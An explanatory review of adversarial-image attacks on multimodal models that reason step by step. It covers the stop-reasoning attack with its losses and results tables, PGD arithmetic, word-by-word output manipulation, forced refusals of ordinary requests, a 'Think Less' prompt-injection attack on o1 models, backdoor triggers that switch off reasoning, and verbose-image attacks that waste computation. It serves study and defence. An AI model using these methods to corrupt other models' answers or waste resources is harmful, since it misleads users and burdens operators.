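# Adversarial images that break chain-of-thought reasoning in multimodal language models

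## How an image enters step-by-step reasoning, and what an adversarial image is

A vision-language model is a language model that takes images as well as text and answers in text. People use these models to describe photographs, read charts and answer questions about pictures. Many of them write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before answering. An adversarial image is one that someone has deliberately altered to make a model err, but that a person would still read correctly. A model that writes out its reasoning can also give an explanation for its wrong answer.

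In *Stop Reasoning! When Multimodal LLM with Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Meets Adversarial Image*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2024) showed a model a photograph of a giant panda, asked "What is the class of the image?" with eight kinds of animal to choose from, and told it to reason first. After they changed the pixel values slightly, by no more than 16 on the usual scale of 0 to 255, the model wrote that this was "a black and white photograph of a bison". It described a shaggy coat, a long mane and an animal standing in the middle of an enclosure with its head tilted, then answered bison. The text is fluent and coherent, and a reader without the photograph would have little reason to doubt it.

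### From pixels to words

Most current vision-language models have the same three parts, which run in sequence, according to *LRCP* (2026), a paper on making these models more efficient. A vision encoder turns the image into a set of vectors. A projector converts those vectors to the format the language model uses, and the language model then processes them alongside the words of the question.

*Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that the encoder in Gemma 3, an open model from Google, divides an image of 896 by 896 pixels into 4,096 patches of 14 by 14 pixels and produces one vector for each. Averaging neighbouring vectors reduces this 64-by-64 grid to 16 by 16, and a linear map carries the resulting 256 vectors into the language model. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a different method for Qwen3-VL, a family of open models from Alibaba,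 in which a small neural network merges each two-by-two block of features into one vector. In Gemma 3, about 2.4 million colour values are reduced to 256 vectors. Both language models receive vectors rather than pixels, so a perturbation to the image can affect the output only by changing those vectors.

The language model writes its output in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, picks one, appends it to the text and starts again, until it picks a special token that ends the output. Write v for the image vectors, q for the question and y₁, y₂, … for the tokens of the output. The probability of a whole output is then

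$$p(y \mid v, q) = \prod_{j} p(y_j \mid v, q, y_1, \dots, y_{j-1})$$

Every factor depends on the image vectors v, so the model can in principle use the image at any point. Every factor also depends on the earlier text, so a wrong word near the start becomes part of the input for everything after it. The probability of the end-of-output token depends on the image too, so an altered image can affect the length of the output as well as its content.

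### Two routes to the answer

The model's output consists of a rationale, which is the reasoning, and a final answer. The model writes the rationale from the image and the question, then writes the answer from the image, the question and the rationale. An altered image can therefore affect the answer in two ways, and both were possible in the bison case. It can affect the answer directly, because the altered vectors are still in the context when the model picks its answer. It can also affect the answer through the rationale, which the model wrote from the same altered vectors.

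*Seeing Right, Writing Wrong* (Zhang, 2026), a study of unattacked images, gives the clearest measurement of how much each route affects the answer. Zhang took 151 photographs, each with a question about left and right, and mirrored them, which reverses the correct answer. Seven open models with up to 8 billion parameters answered each question once directly and once with a rationale. When answering directly, they chose the answer that was correct for the original photograph 69.6 percentage points more often when shown the original than when shown its mirror image, so their answers mostly followed the picture. Zhang then kept the rationale each model had written for the original, removed its concluding sentence, and replaced the photograph with its mirror image. The difference fell to 3.4 points. In 125 cases the reused rationale contained a false statement about left and right, and the models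 did not use the image to correct it in any of them.

Editing the text had the opposite effect. On rendered scenes of overlapping shapes, Zhang replaced the first spatial claim in the rationale with the true one and let the model continue. Five of six models were then 14.3 to 34.9 points more accurate than when they answered directly. The sixth, Molmo-7B-D, was 12.3 points less accurate, partly because it often drew the wrong conclusion from a true statement when the question reversed it.

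A model's reliance on the image also changes as it generates text. Sammani and Deligiannis (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Token Retention in Multimodal Reasoning*, measured attention, the internal weighting that determines how much each earlier token contributes to the next one, in eight open models. Attention to the image peaks within the first few tens of generated tokens and then declines, while attention to the model's own text rises. Because attention weights are weak evidence of cause, the researchers also deleted every image token partway through the output. On LogicVista, a test of visual logic, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 50.9% with the image in place throughout, 34.4% when the image was removed after 50 tokens and 49.1% when it was removed after 200. But the 32-billion-parameter version still lost more than five points when the image was removed after 200 tokens, and on HallusionBench, a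 test built around visual illusions, the 8-billion version lost nothing even when it was removed after 50.

Some evidence points the other way. *Relational Bottleneck Models* (2026) points out that the image stays in the context while the model picks its answer, so the answer may not rest on the rationale. It cites earlier work in which models often ignored the rationale and attended to the image. Zhang also tested six closed models by swapping in an image that contradicted a correct statement the model had written. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6-Astra and Gemini-4-Argon followed the image. Qwen3.8-Max, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and HY4, which Zhang queried with reasoning mode off, kept to their text, as the open models had. A model can therefore re-check the image, though many do not.

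The two routes also seem to use partly different parts of the network. In *Matching Object or Relation?* (2026), researchers switched off three attention heads, small units inside the network's layers, in the open model Gemma-4-26B. The accuracy of its direct answers on a test of abstract visual relations fell to chance, but returned to 100% when the model used a chain of thought.

Zhang's questions were two-way choices about spatial relations, and the swapped images were not adversarial, so the numbers do not transfer directly to an attack. They do suggest that in most open models, an attacker who gets the model to write a false description early has probably changed the answer too. If the description stays true, the attacker has to change the answer despite it. Wang and colleagues' stop-reasoning attack avoids this problem by making the model skip the rationale, so the image can only affect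 the answer directly.

### Reasoning on request and reasoning by training

"Chain of thought" can mean two things, which the literature does not always distinguish. One is reasoning that the prompt asks for, as in the 2024 experiments, where Wang and colleagues instructed their models to write a rationale of at least three sentences and then infer the answer. The models were MiniGPT4, OpenFlamingo and LLaVA, open systems with mostly 7 to 9 billion parameters. LLaVA needed extra training before it could produce a rationale.

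A reasoning model, by contrast, has learned to reason at length before answering, usually through reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs. The survey *From Perception to Reasoning* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) lists both kinds and marks which methods rely on a prompt and which on fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or both. Reasoning models can write far more than three sentences, which gives them more room to notice a mistake but also puts more of their own text between the image and the answer. *Look Light, Think Heavy* (2026) reports that in long chains, multimodal reasoning models attend disproportionately to their own reasoning and neglect the image, and *More Thinking, Less Seeing?* (2025) found that attention to the image drops further as the chain grows. A result about a three-sentence rationale in a 2023 model is therefore weak evidence about a current reasoning model,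 in either direction.

Written reasoning can also go wrong without an attacker. On Zhang's main set of 2,850 spatial questions, chain-of-thought reasoning lowered accuracy in seven of eight open models, by up to 9.2 points. The one reasoning-trained model in the group lost 1.4 points. A false rationale alone doesn't show that an image was tampered with, so an attack study needs the error rate on clean images as its baseline.

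### The perturbation budget and how an attack uses it

*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) showed that changes almost invisible to a person could make a classifier mislabel an image, and called such altered images adversarial examples. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) showed that a single quick calculation could produce them.

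The direction of the change matters much more than its size. Szegedy and colleagues added random noise to pictures of handwritten digits until people could hardly read them, and a classifier still got about half of them right. Changes less than a tenth as large, but computed to fool the classifier, reduced its accuracy to zero. Goodfellow and colleagues explained this using a unit that multiplies each of n inputs by a weight and adds up the results. If every input moves by ε in the direction that raises the sum, and the weights have average size m, the sum rises by ε × m × n. With 10,000 inputs, an average weight size of 0.01 and a change of 1 per input, it rises by 100. The combined effect therefore grows with the number of pixels, even when the change to each pixel stays tiny.

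The perturbation budget, written ε, is the most that any single value may change:

$$\max |x_{adv} - x| \le \varepsilon$$

Here x is the original image and x_adv the altered one. The limit applies to each pixel's red, green and blue values separately. Wang and colleagues used ε = 16 out of 255 in their main experiments and tried budgets from 2 to 32. The budget is only a proxy for visibility, because the same change can be easier to see in a clear sky than in foliage. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, use this kind of limit and leave richer notions of visual similarity to future research.

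Within the budget, the attacker searches for the change that does most damage. The standard method is projected gradient descent (PGD). It needs a loss L, a number that grows as the model's output moves away from the correct one. The gradient of L tells the attacker, for every pixel value, whether raising it slightly would raise or lower the loss. PGD then repeats one update:

$$x_{t+1} = \Pi\left(x_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L)\right)$$

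The sign function keeps only the sign of each gradient component and discards its size, so every value moves up or down by the same step α. The projection Π pulls back any value that has left the budget. In a targeted attack, which aims for a particular wrong answer, the attacker measures the loss against that answer and lowers it instead of raising it.

With ε = 16, a pixel value of 120 can move only between 104 and 136. This example uses a step of 10, which is large but keeps the arithmetic short.

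| Step | Value before | Sign of gradient | After a step of 10 | After clipping to 104–136 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | + | 130 | 130 |
| 2 | 130 | + | 140 | 136 |
| 3 | 136 | − | 126 | 126 |

In the second step, the update takes the pixel past the limit to 140, and the projection returns it to 136. By the third step, all the other pixels have changed too, and lowering this one is the better choice. Pixel values must also stay between 0 and 255, so a value that starts at 250 may move only between 234 and 255. The method of Goodfellow and colleagues is the special case of a single step as large as the budget, which would take our pixel from 120 to 136 or 104.

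In a vision-language model, the gradient must pass from the output text back through the language model, the projector and the encoder to the pixels. With chain-of-thought reasoning, changing the image also changes the rationale the model would write, so a gradient computed on the old rationale becomes outdated. Wang and colleagues used a stored output and regenerated it periodically, because generating a full answer at every optimization step would have taken too long.

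PGD has become standard partly because of a result by Mądry and colleagues. They ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of five images, and the final losses were nearly the same every time. They concluded that other attacks relying on gradients alone were unlikely to do much better, and they used PGD images for adversarial training, in which a model learns from attacked inputs. Their networks were small classifiers of digits and objects, so a failed PGD attack on a model that writes paragraphs is weaker evidence that no attack would succeed.

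### What the attacker knows and what the attacker controls

Computing that gradient requires full access to the model's weights, and an attack with such access is called a white-box attack. Wang and colleagues left GPT-4 out of their experiments because they could not obtain its gradients. An attacker can target a closed model like this by sending it many queries and learning from the replies, or by computing the image on models whose weights are available and then trying it on the closed one. The second approach, called a transfer attack, works because different networks share some weaknesses, though the image is usually less effective on the closed model. In Szegedy and colleagues' first tests, images that always fooled one digit classifier fooled a smaller network of the same type in 20.3% of cases, while images made for the smaller network fooled the larger one in 6.6%.

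An attacker may also have access to only part of a model, such as its vision encoder. Gemma 3 uses an encoder called SigLIP, and Qwen3-VL's encoder began as a published checkpoint of SigLIP's successor, SigLIP-2. Anyone can download these encoders. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) describes an attack that moves the encoder's output vectors for an image of a military tank towards those for an ambulance, so that the model describes an ambulance. In *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models*, Jain, Arık and Thakur (2026) warn that models can inherit the weaknesses of the encoders they build on. Their survey tabulates experiments from 65 studies, of which 36 assume the attacker has no inside knowledge of the target and 16 assume full access.

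All the attacks on reasoning described here share the same threat model, meaning the assumptions about who can do what. The attacker controls the image, while the user writes honest text and wants a correct answer. The harm is an answer that is wrong, missing or endless. Since the attacker often cannot know what the user will ask, some studies set a harder goal. *Attention Hijacking* (2026) seeks a single altered image that makes a model give the same chosen response to many different questions. The person who alters the image may have a good reason. In *Answer It or Not?*, Bai, Ren and colleagues (2026) alter photographs to protect privacy, so that a model refuses intrusive questions about them but still answers legitimate ones.

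The attack success rate is the share of attempts that meet the attacker's stated goal. Causing any wrong answer is easier than causing a particular one, so success rates from different papers are comparable only when the goals match.

The attacks covered here worsen a model's answer to a harmless request, whereas a jailbreak uses an image to get content that the model's developers trained it to refuse. An adversarial image also works without readable text, which influences a model through words that a person could read too, and without a backdoor, which requires the attacker to have tampered with the model's training.

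## Attacks on the answer, the reasoning text and the decision to reason

A model that reasons first writes a rationale of several sentences before its final answer, so an attacker who can compute gradients has to choose which part of the output to attack. In a study presented at the language-modelling conference COLM in 2024, Wang and colleagues compared attacks on the answer alone, on the answer together with the rationale, and on the model's decision to write a rationale at all.

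The models in this founding study, MiniGPT4, OpenFlamingo and LLaVA-1.5, all date from 2023 and are now several generations old. None of them is a reasoning model. The same loss functions would work on any newer model with open weights, but the accuracy figures may not carry over.

### The set-up and an example

The questions came from two multiple-choice test sets, A-OKVQA and ScienceQA. Answering A-OKVQA's questions about photographs requires common sense, while ScienceQA's questions draw on elementary and high school science curricula. Each attack started from a slightly noisy copy of the image and ran for at most 200 steps of projected gradient descent, within the budget of 16.

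For each model, Wang and colleagues kept only the questions that it answered correctly with chain of thought. An attack cannot spoil an answer that is already wrong, and two of the three attacks need a rationale to work on. Every model therefore scores 100% with chain of thought on the clean images. They measured accuracy after the attack, so lower accuracy means a more successful attack.

Suppose a model is given a photograph of a street and asked which vehicle is in front of the building: (A) a truck, (B) an aeroplane, (C) a bicycle or (D) a bus. The scene follows an example in the paper's appendix, but the question and the attacked outputs are made up. On the clean image, the model writes that there is a building on the left with a bicycle in front of it and that it sees no trucks or aeroplanes, then answers (C).

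### Three losses

The answer attack uses only the choice letter. Write t_clean for the output the model gave earlier, t_adv for its output on the altered image, and g(t) for the letter extracted from the answer sentence of a text t. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{ans} = \mathrm{CE}\big(g(t_{adv}),\, g(t_{clean})\big)$$

CE stands for cross-entropy, which here is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the original letter. If the model gives C a probability of 0.9, the loss is about 0.11, and if the probability falls to 0.1, the loss rises to 2.30. The attack changes the pixels to raise this loss, and it can succeed with any wrong letter. The loss doesn't depend on letters elsewhere in the reasoning or on the length of the output. In the street example, the attack succeeds if the model ends with (A), whatever it wrote before.

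Nothing in this loss refers to the rationale, yet the rationale usually changed as well. Among successful answer attacks, it differed from the original in every case on MiniGPT4, in 97.89% of cases on LLaVA and in 84.25% on OpenFlamingo. The model in our example might now write that a truck stands in front of the building. This led Wang and colleagues to attack the rationale directly, with

$$\mathcal{L}_{rat} = \mathrm{KL}\big(r_{adv},\, r_{clean}\big) + \mathcal{L}_{ans}$$

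where r_adv and r_clean are the rationale parts of the two outputs. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. At each position in the rationale, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the KL term compares these probabilities with those from the clean image. Raising it drives the rationale away from the original in any direction.

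Rewarding divergence in any direction is a weakness, because the loss ignores whether a change matters for the question. Suppose the model is choosing between "large" and "tall" to describe the building at one position, and between "bicycle" and "truck" at another. If the attack turns probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 into 0.1 and 0.9 at both positions, the divergence at each is 0.9 × ln 9 − 0.1 × ln 9, or about 1.76. Changing "large" to "tall" therefore raises the loss as much as changing "bicycle" to "truck", although only the vehicle matters for the question.

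The stop-reasoning attack tries to get rid of the rationale:

$$\mathcal{L}_{stop} = -\mathrm{CE}\big(t_{adv},\, t_{tar}\big) + \mathcal{L}_{ans}$$

The target t_tar is a short template: the words "The answer is", empty brackets for the letter, and the token that ends the output. Because of the minus sign, raising this loss brings the output closer to the template. A letter naturally follows "The answer is", and the second term pushes that letter away from C. The model in our example would write only that the answer is (A), even though the prompt asked for reasoning first. It would never mention the bicycle, so no true statement in its text would contradict the wrong letter.

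### Why the attack scores a stored text

To compute any of these losses, the attacker needs the probabilities of the tokens in an output at every step of the search. Generating an output takes one pass through the language model per token. If the text already exists, a single pass gives the probabilities of all its tokens, because everything before each token is already known.

With an output of 80 tokens, writing a new text at each of 200 steps would take 16,000 passes, while scoring a stored text would take 200. Wang and colleagues scored a stored text and had the model write a new one every ten steps, which would take 1,800 passes in this example (200 for scoring and 20 × 80 = 1,600 for writing).

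The drawback is that the stored rationale goes out of date. The attack measures the probability of the letter after that rationale, but the model may now write a different one. For example, the letter may have flipped to (A) after the old rationale, while a new rationale would mention the bicycle again and lead back to (C). Refreshing the text every ten steps limits this mismatch but doesn't remove it.

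The mismatch matters because the search stopped as soon as the letter was wrong in the scored text. The model then wrote a complete output for the final image, and if that output gave the right answer, the question counted as correct and the attack did not resume. The new output can disagree with the scored text when the model writes a rationale. Without chain of thought, the two can hardly disagree, because the output is little more than the letter. Some of the robustness that the study credits to reasoning may therefore come from attacks that stopped too early.

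For the stop-reasoning attack, the search also required the answer to appear in the first sentence. This requirement makes the search less likely to stop early because of a misleading score, and may partly explain why this attack did better.

### What the attacks did to accuracy

The table gives the percentage of questions each model answered correctly. The rows without chain of thought use the same questions as the others.

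| Test set | Reasoning and attack | MiniGPT4-7B | MiniGPT4-13B | OpenFlamingo | LLaVA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-OKVQA | No chain of thought, clean image | 61.38 | 42.65 | 34.80 | 92.21 |
| A-OKVQA | No chain of thought, answer attack | 0.76 | 1.45 | 3.52 | 0.74 |
| A-OKVQA | Chain of thought, answer attack | 16.06 | 17.97 | 11.14 | 36.22 |
| A-OKVQA | Chain of thought, rationale attack | 29.06 | 36.84 | 10.79 | 21.88 |
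| A-OKVQA | Chain of thought, stop-reasoning attack | 2.87 | 10.53 | 4.95 | 12.02 |
| ScienceQA | No chain of thought, clean image | 66.28 | 63.64 | 34.55 | 83.17 |
| ScienceQA | No chain of thought, answer attack | 1.17 | 13.75 | 3.66 | 1.13 |
| ScienceQA | Chain of thought, answer attack | 31.51 | 33.78 | 34.73 | 56.96 |
| ScienceQA | Chain of thought, rationale attack | 44.40 | 45.69 | 28.87 | 49.27 |
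| ScienceQA | Chain of thought, stop-reasoning attack | 11.20 | 30.89 | 20.04 | 22.39 |

The effect was largest for LLaVA on ScienceQA. When it answered directly, LLaVA still got 1.13% of the questions right under the answer attack. When it reasoned first, it got 56.96% right under the same attack and 49.27% under the rationale attack, but only 22.39% under the stop-reasoning attack. Stop-reasoning was the most damaging of the three attacks on chain of thought for every model on both test sets.

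The stop-reasoning attack still left more correct answers than the answer attack did on models that never reasoned. Wang and colleagues suggest this is because the prompts differ, as only one includes a request for a rationale, and because the attack doesn't always suppress the reasoning. MiniGPT4, for example, still reasoned on 5.35% of the A-OKVQA questions. The paper lists two examples as successes even though the model stopped before giving any answer, so the stop-reasoning figures reflect missing answers as well as wrong ones. Checking outputs for a missing rationale raised too many false alarms to be a workable defence, because simple images often need no reasoning.

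Wang and colleagues repeated the tests on MiniGPT4 and OpenFlamingo with half the budget, ε = 8. Stop-reasoning again left the lowest accuracy in every case with chain of thought, from 2.68% for MiniGPT4 on A-OKVQA to 31.71% for OpenFlamingo on ScienceQA. For MiniGPT4 on ScienceQA, it was also the most effective attack across budgets from 2 to 32, though beyond a certain point a larger budget didn't help.

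Under the answer attack, MiniGPT4 kept 25.55% of its ScienceQA answers at ε = 8 and 31.51% at ε = 16, so the attack was weaker with the larger budget. A perfect search would do at least as well at ε = 16, because any image allowed at ε = 8 is also allowed there. The search therefore missed better images, and the accuracies in the table are upper bounds on accuracy under the best possible attack.

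Making the model give a particular wrong answer was harder. In a separate test on MiniGPT4, Wang and colleagues picked a wrong choice at random and tried to make the model select it. The figures here are success rates, so a higher number means the attack worked more often.

| Reasoning and attack | A-OKVQA | ScienceQA |
|---|---|---|
| No chain of thought, answer attack | 86.92 | 85.27 |
| Chain of thought, answer attack | 61.19 | 49.87 |
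| Chain of thought, rationale attack | 52.23 | 38.22 |
| Chain of thought, stop-reasoning attack | 62.84 | 64.91 |

Stop-reasoning was again the most successful attack on chain of thought, but on A-OKVQA it beat the answer attack by less than two points. On both test sets, its success rate was more than 20 points below the rate against a model that answers directly. So an attacker can usually make the model answer wrongly by suppressing the rationale, but has less control over which wrong answer it gives.

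### Why the rationale gets in the way

To find out what separates successful attacks from failures, Wang and colleagues examined 100 A-OKVQA questions per model under the rationale attack and classified the changes in the reasoning text as key or trivial. A key change alters words that are crucial for working out the answer, while a trivial change alters only other words. In one trivial change, the answer depended on the word "books", which stayed in place while the text around it changed.

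Successful attacks usually involved key changes to the rationale. When the rationale stayed the same or changed only trivially, the model tended to keep its correct answer. In the street example, the attacker can make the model describe the building as tall, the street as empty and the weather as grey, but the model will probably still answer (C) as long as it mentions the bicycle. The attacker has to find the one fact the answer depends on and make the model misstate it, and Wang and colleagues argue that both are hard.

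The sorted sample shows only a correlation. An image that was easy to attack might have produced both the false fact and the wrong answer without one causing the other. Zhang's editing experiments support a causal link, since most of the open models tested followed a rationale even when the picture contradicted it, but the images in those experiments were not adversarial.

The same account explains why reasoning hardly helped on a simpler task. Wang and colleagues built multiple-choice questions from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and asked only for the class of the image. Without chain of thought, the answer attack reduced accuracy to zero with 4, 8 and 16 classes. With chain of thought, accuracy was 4.19%, 1.06% and 3.32%, respectively. It was lowest with eight classes, perhaps because several of them were dogs that look alike. In a task like this, the key fact in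 the rationale is the answer itself, so an attack that makes the model see a bison makes both the rationale and the answer wrong.

The difficulty of finding the key fact also helps to explain why, in the main table, the rationale attack was less effective than the answer attack on MiniGPT4, even though it targets more of the output. This was true at both model sizes and on both test sets. On A-OKVQA, the 7-billion-parameter version kept 29.06% of its answers under the rationale attack and 16.06% under the answer attack.

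Adding the KL term can weaken an attack because the two terms share the same pixels. At each step, every pixel value moves in the direction that raises the sum of the terms. If brightening a pixel would raise the answer term but lower the KL term by more, the pixel gets darker. Part of the budget then goes into rewording that doesn't affect the answer. On MiniGPT4, the KL term may also have had little to add, since every successful answer attack changed the rationale even without it.

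LLaVA doesn't fit this explanation so well. Its rationale had changed in nearly 98% of successful answer attacks, but the rationale attack still lowered its A-OKVQA accuracy further, from 36.22% to 21.88%. For OpenFlamingo on ScienceQA, the rationale attack did better than the answer attack at ε = 16 but slightly worse at ε = 8. Attacking the whole rationale works better than attacking the answer for some models and budgets and worse for others, and these experiments aren't enough to predict which.

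Later work has targeted the key facts directly. In *Disrupting Hierarchical Reasoning*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried to stop reasoning models such as o3 and GPT-5 from working out where a photograph was taken. Their method, ReasonBreak, divides the photograph into blocks, links each block to the geographic clues in it, such as a type of forest or a style of architecture, and alters the block so that it no longer matches those clues. At the level of a city block, it protected 33.5% of locations, against 16.8% for the strongest earlier method. This fits the idea that the key facts are the right target, although other differences between the two methods could account for some of the gain.

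### How much protection the rationale gives

Wang and colleagues write in their introduction that models with chain of thought show "considerably higher robustness", but in a later heading they write that chain of thought "marginally enhances" robustness. The *Survey of Adversarial Robustness in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) repeats the weaker claim, calling the improvement limited.

How much chain of thought improves robustness depends on the attack. Under the answer attack, it raised accuracy by 7.6 points (OpenFlamingo on A-OKVQA) to 55.8 points (LLaVA on ScienceQA). But an attacker can choose the most effective attack, so the fairer comparison uses the results for the stop-reasoning attack. There, the advantage shrinks to 1.4 to 11.3 points on A-OKVQA and 10.0 to 21.3 points on ScienceQA. At least on ScienceQA, the remaining advantage is too large to support the paper's conclusion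 that stop-reasoning eliminates the extra robustness.

The choice of questions makes chain of thought look better than it is. With chain of thought, every model starts from 100%. Without it, OpenFlamingo answered only about 35% of the same questions correctly before any attack, so it had far fewer correct answers to lose. A rough correction is to divide the accuracy under attack by the accuracy on clean images:

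| Model and test set | No chain of thought, answer attack | Chain of thought, answer attack | Chain of thought, stop-reasoning attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenFlamingo, A-OKVQA | 3.52 / 34.80 = 10.1% | 11.14% | 4.95% |
| MiniGPT4-13B, ScienceQA | 13.75 / 63.64 = 21.6% | 33.78% | 30.89% |
| LLaVA, ScienceQA | 1.13 / 83.17 = 1.4% | 56.96% | 22.39% |

After the correction, the advantage of chain of thought almost disappears for OpenFlamingo on A-OKVQA under the answer attack, and under the stop-reasoning attack the model does worse with chain of thought than without it. The correction changes almost nothing for LLaVA on ScienceQA. Chain of thought therefore protects some combinations of model and task, but for others the apparent protection is mostly a product of the sample.

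The correction can't account for questions that a model gets right only when it answers directly, because they were never in the sample. Such questions could be common, since chain of thought lowered accuracy in most of the open models in Zhang's spatial tests. A fair comparison would attack each mode on all the questions, or at least on those the model answers correctly in that mode.

Another bias, in the opposite direction, may make the attacks look somewhat stronger against chain of thought than they are. Some of the answers that a model got right with chain of thought were probably lucky, and even a random change to the image might have made the model get them wrong. The main results include no figures for random noise of the same size, which would have shown how many answers were lost this way.

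### Controlling the output word by word

The stop-reasoning attack controls only the opening of the output and the choice letter. A different group, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Attention! You Vision Language Model Could Be Maliciously Manipulated*, tried to control every token. In their Vision-language model Manipulation Attack, the attacker chooses a text y and changes the image's pixels, within the budget, to make p(y | v, q), the probability that the model writes y, as high as possible.

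Their first attempt used projected gradient descent on LLaVA and failed to produce the chosen texts. They attribute this partly to the objective, a long product of probabilities, each conditional on the earlier words. The search easily gets stuck at an image that no small step improves. They also attribute the failure to the clipping step, which interrupts the gradient whenever a pixel reaches the limit of the budget.

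They replaced both parts of the method. The new search uses Adam, a standard optimizer that keeps running averages of the gradient and of its square, and adjusts its steps accordingly. Instead of clipping, it describes each pixel by an unrestricted number z and computes

$$x_{adv} = x_{low} + \sigma(z)\,(x_{high} - x_{low})$$

where x_low and x_high are the limits of the budget and σ is a smooth function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. For the earlier example of a pixel at 120 with limits of 104 and 136, z = 0 leaves the value at 120, z = 2 raises it to about 132, and no value of z can take it past 136.

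This method succeeded far more often. The researchers tested 500 combinations of prompt, image and target text on each of four open models: LLaVA, Phi-3, Qwen2-VL and DeepSeek-VL. GPT-4o rated the attack successful in 78% to 100% of cases, depending on the model and the prompt. The attack could make all four models write the full name of a machine-learning conference when they were asked to describe an image.

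Mądry and colleagues had concluded from small image classifiers that other gradient-based attacks were unlikely to do much better than projected gradient descent, but one did on a model that writes sentences. The 2024 study used projected gradient descent throughout, so a better search might have broken some of the answers that survived.

The attack can also make a model deny that an object is in the picture. Using 518 images, Xiaosen Wang and colleagues asked each model whether the image contained an object that was in fact there. The models wrongly said no in 0.34% to 6.69% of cases on clean images, and in at least 98.97% of cases when the attack had a perturbation budget of 4/255. They also tested whether the attack could make the models refuse ordinary requests that they normally answer. At the same budget, all four models refused at least 88.20% of the time.

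Some of the images still worked when the question changed. One altered image made LLaVA name Vint Cerf as the inventor of the World Wide Web, and LLaVA gave the same wrong name when asked who is known as the web's father. The attacker would not have needed to know the user's exact words, though both questions were about the same thing.

With word-by-word control, an attacker targeting the model's reasoning would not need to find the key fact. The attacker could write a false rationale, with a truck in front of the building, and search for an image that makes the model reproduce it. The 2025 study did not show this, as none of its eight tasks involved a chain of thought. Longer target texts were also harder to produce, and even a three-sentence rationale is much longer than the name of a conference. Forcing the opening words of an answer is a more modest goal, which the stop-reasoning attack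 had already achieved on older models. Both attacks require full access to the model, and images from the Manipulation Attack transferred poorly to models with a different architecture.

### Can an image stop a reasoning model from reasoning?

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a repeat of the stop-reasoning attack on a vision-language model released in 2025 or 2026. The closest evidence comes from text.

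Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, in *Trading inference-time compute for adversarial robustness*, describe a "Think Less" attack on two OpenAI reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini. They started from the observation that these models are easier to fool when they reason only briefly. In arithmetic tests, for example, an attacker could insert text into a part of the prompt that the model had been told to ignore, to try to make it answer 42 to every problem. The more the model reasoned, the less often this worked.

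The "Think Less" attack combined 64 worked examples of the model doing what the attacker wanted with wording, discovered by human testers, that was meant to cut the reasoning short. The examples were enough to mislead the models when they reasoned little. Compared with an ordinary attack that used examples alone, the added wording made the attack much more successful on o1-mini and cut that model's reasoning considerably. It had less effect on o1-preview, although the researchers note that other wording might work better there. Most of their other attacks left the amount of reasoning roughly unchanged, so an attacker has to aim for this effect specifically. A monitor can also detect the effect easily by flagging unusually short chains of thought.

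"Think Less" is only partly similar to stop-reasoning. It uses text that a person could read to get the model to follow a bad instruction, while an adversarial image has to suppress the reasoning and make the model misread the picture at the same time.

Two other studies of text-only models show that reasoning can be switched off. *To Think or Not to Think* (2025) reports that attackers who tamper with the training of open reasoning models, including the DeepSeek-R1 series, can plant a trigger phrase that makes the models answer without thinking. Without the phrase, the models reason normally. *Process or Result?* (2025) describes an accidental case in which DeepSeek-R1 stopped thinking and gave no answer to some mathematical word problems when the prompt contained reasoning it had written earlier for the same problem. The first study's attack is outside the threat model here because it requires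 access to the training process.

Tests of newer models have used adversarial images that were not designed to stop the model from reasoning. Zaremba and colleagues and *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) tested OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude on a ready-made set of images meant to produce wrong descriptions. ReasonBreak plants false clues in the chain of thought but lets it run to the end. In *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Latent Reasoning Models* (2026), an attack with full access to the model cut Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy from 42.00% to 8.67% on V*, a test of finding small details in large images, even though the model still wrote out its reasoning.

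A stop-reasoning attack on a reasoning model would also need a different template. These models usually write their reasoning in a separate section before the answer, and some always begin with it. The attacker would have to make the model close that section immediately, even though training has strongly reinforced reasoning first. In *When Thinking Hurts* (2026), for example, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking wrote a chain of thought for every one of 1,000 questions about whether an object was in an unaltered image.

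InternVL3, another model in that study, sometimes skipped its reasoning without any attack. It wrongly reported an object in 13.1% of cases when it skipped its reasoning and in 6.0% when it wrote it out, though the two groups of questions may have differed in difficulty. A model that already skips its reasoning on some questions is probably easier to attack this way.

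## Images that make a model write far too much

An image can also keep the model writing long after it should have finished, which is the opposite of the stop-reasoning attack. The answer may still be correct, but the user waits longer and whoever runs the model pays for the extra computation.

### The token that ends an output

A model stops writing when it picks the end-of-sequence token or reaches the operator's token limit. Gao, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Inducing High Energy-Latency of Large Vision-Language Models with Verbose Images*, measured energy use and response time and found that both rise roughly in line with output length. An attacker can therefore waste computation just by making the output longer.

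If the end token has the same probability p at every step, the average output is 1/p tokens long, so an image that cuts p from 0.02 to 0.002 raises the average from 50 tokens to 500. In real text the probability varies widely, since a caption is much more likely to end after a full stop than in the middle of a phrase. Many of the tests below also used greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable token, so the output continues until the end token is the most probable.

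Gao and colleagues built their attack, Verbose Images, around this probability. For an output of N tokens, it lowers

$$\mathcal{L}_{end} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p(\text{end} \mid v, q, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1})$$

This has a limited effect if the model keeps writing the same words, because a finished caption leaves little to add. The attack therefore has two more terms. An uncertainty term makes the next-token probabilities more equal, so the model strays from its original caption. A diversity term makes the hidden states, the vectors that the network computes for each token, vary as much as possible by raising the nuclear norm of the matrix they form. The nuclear norm is the sum of the matrix's singular values, and it roughly measures how many independent directions the vectors cover.

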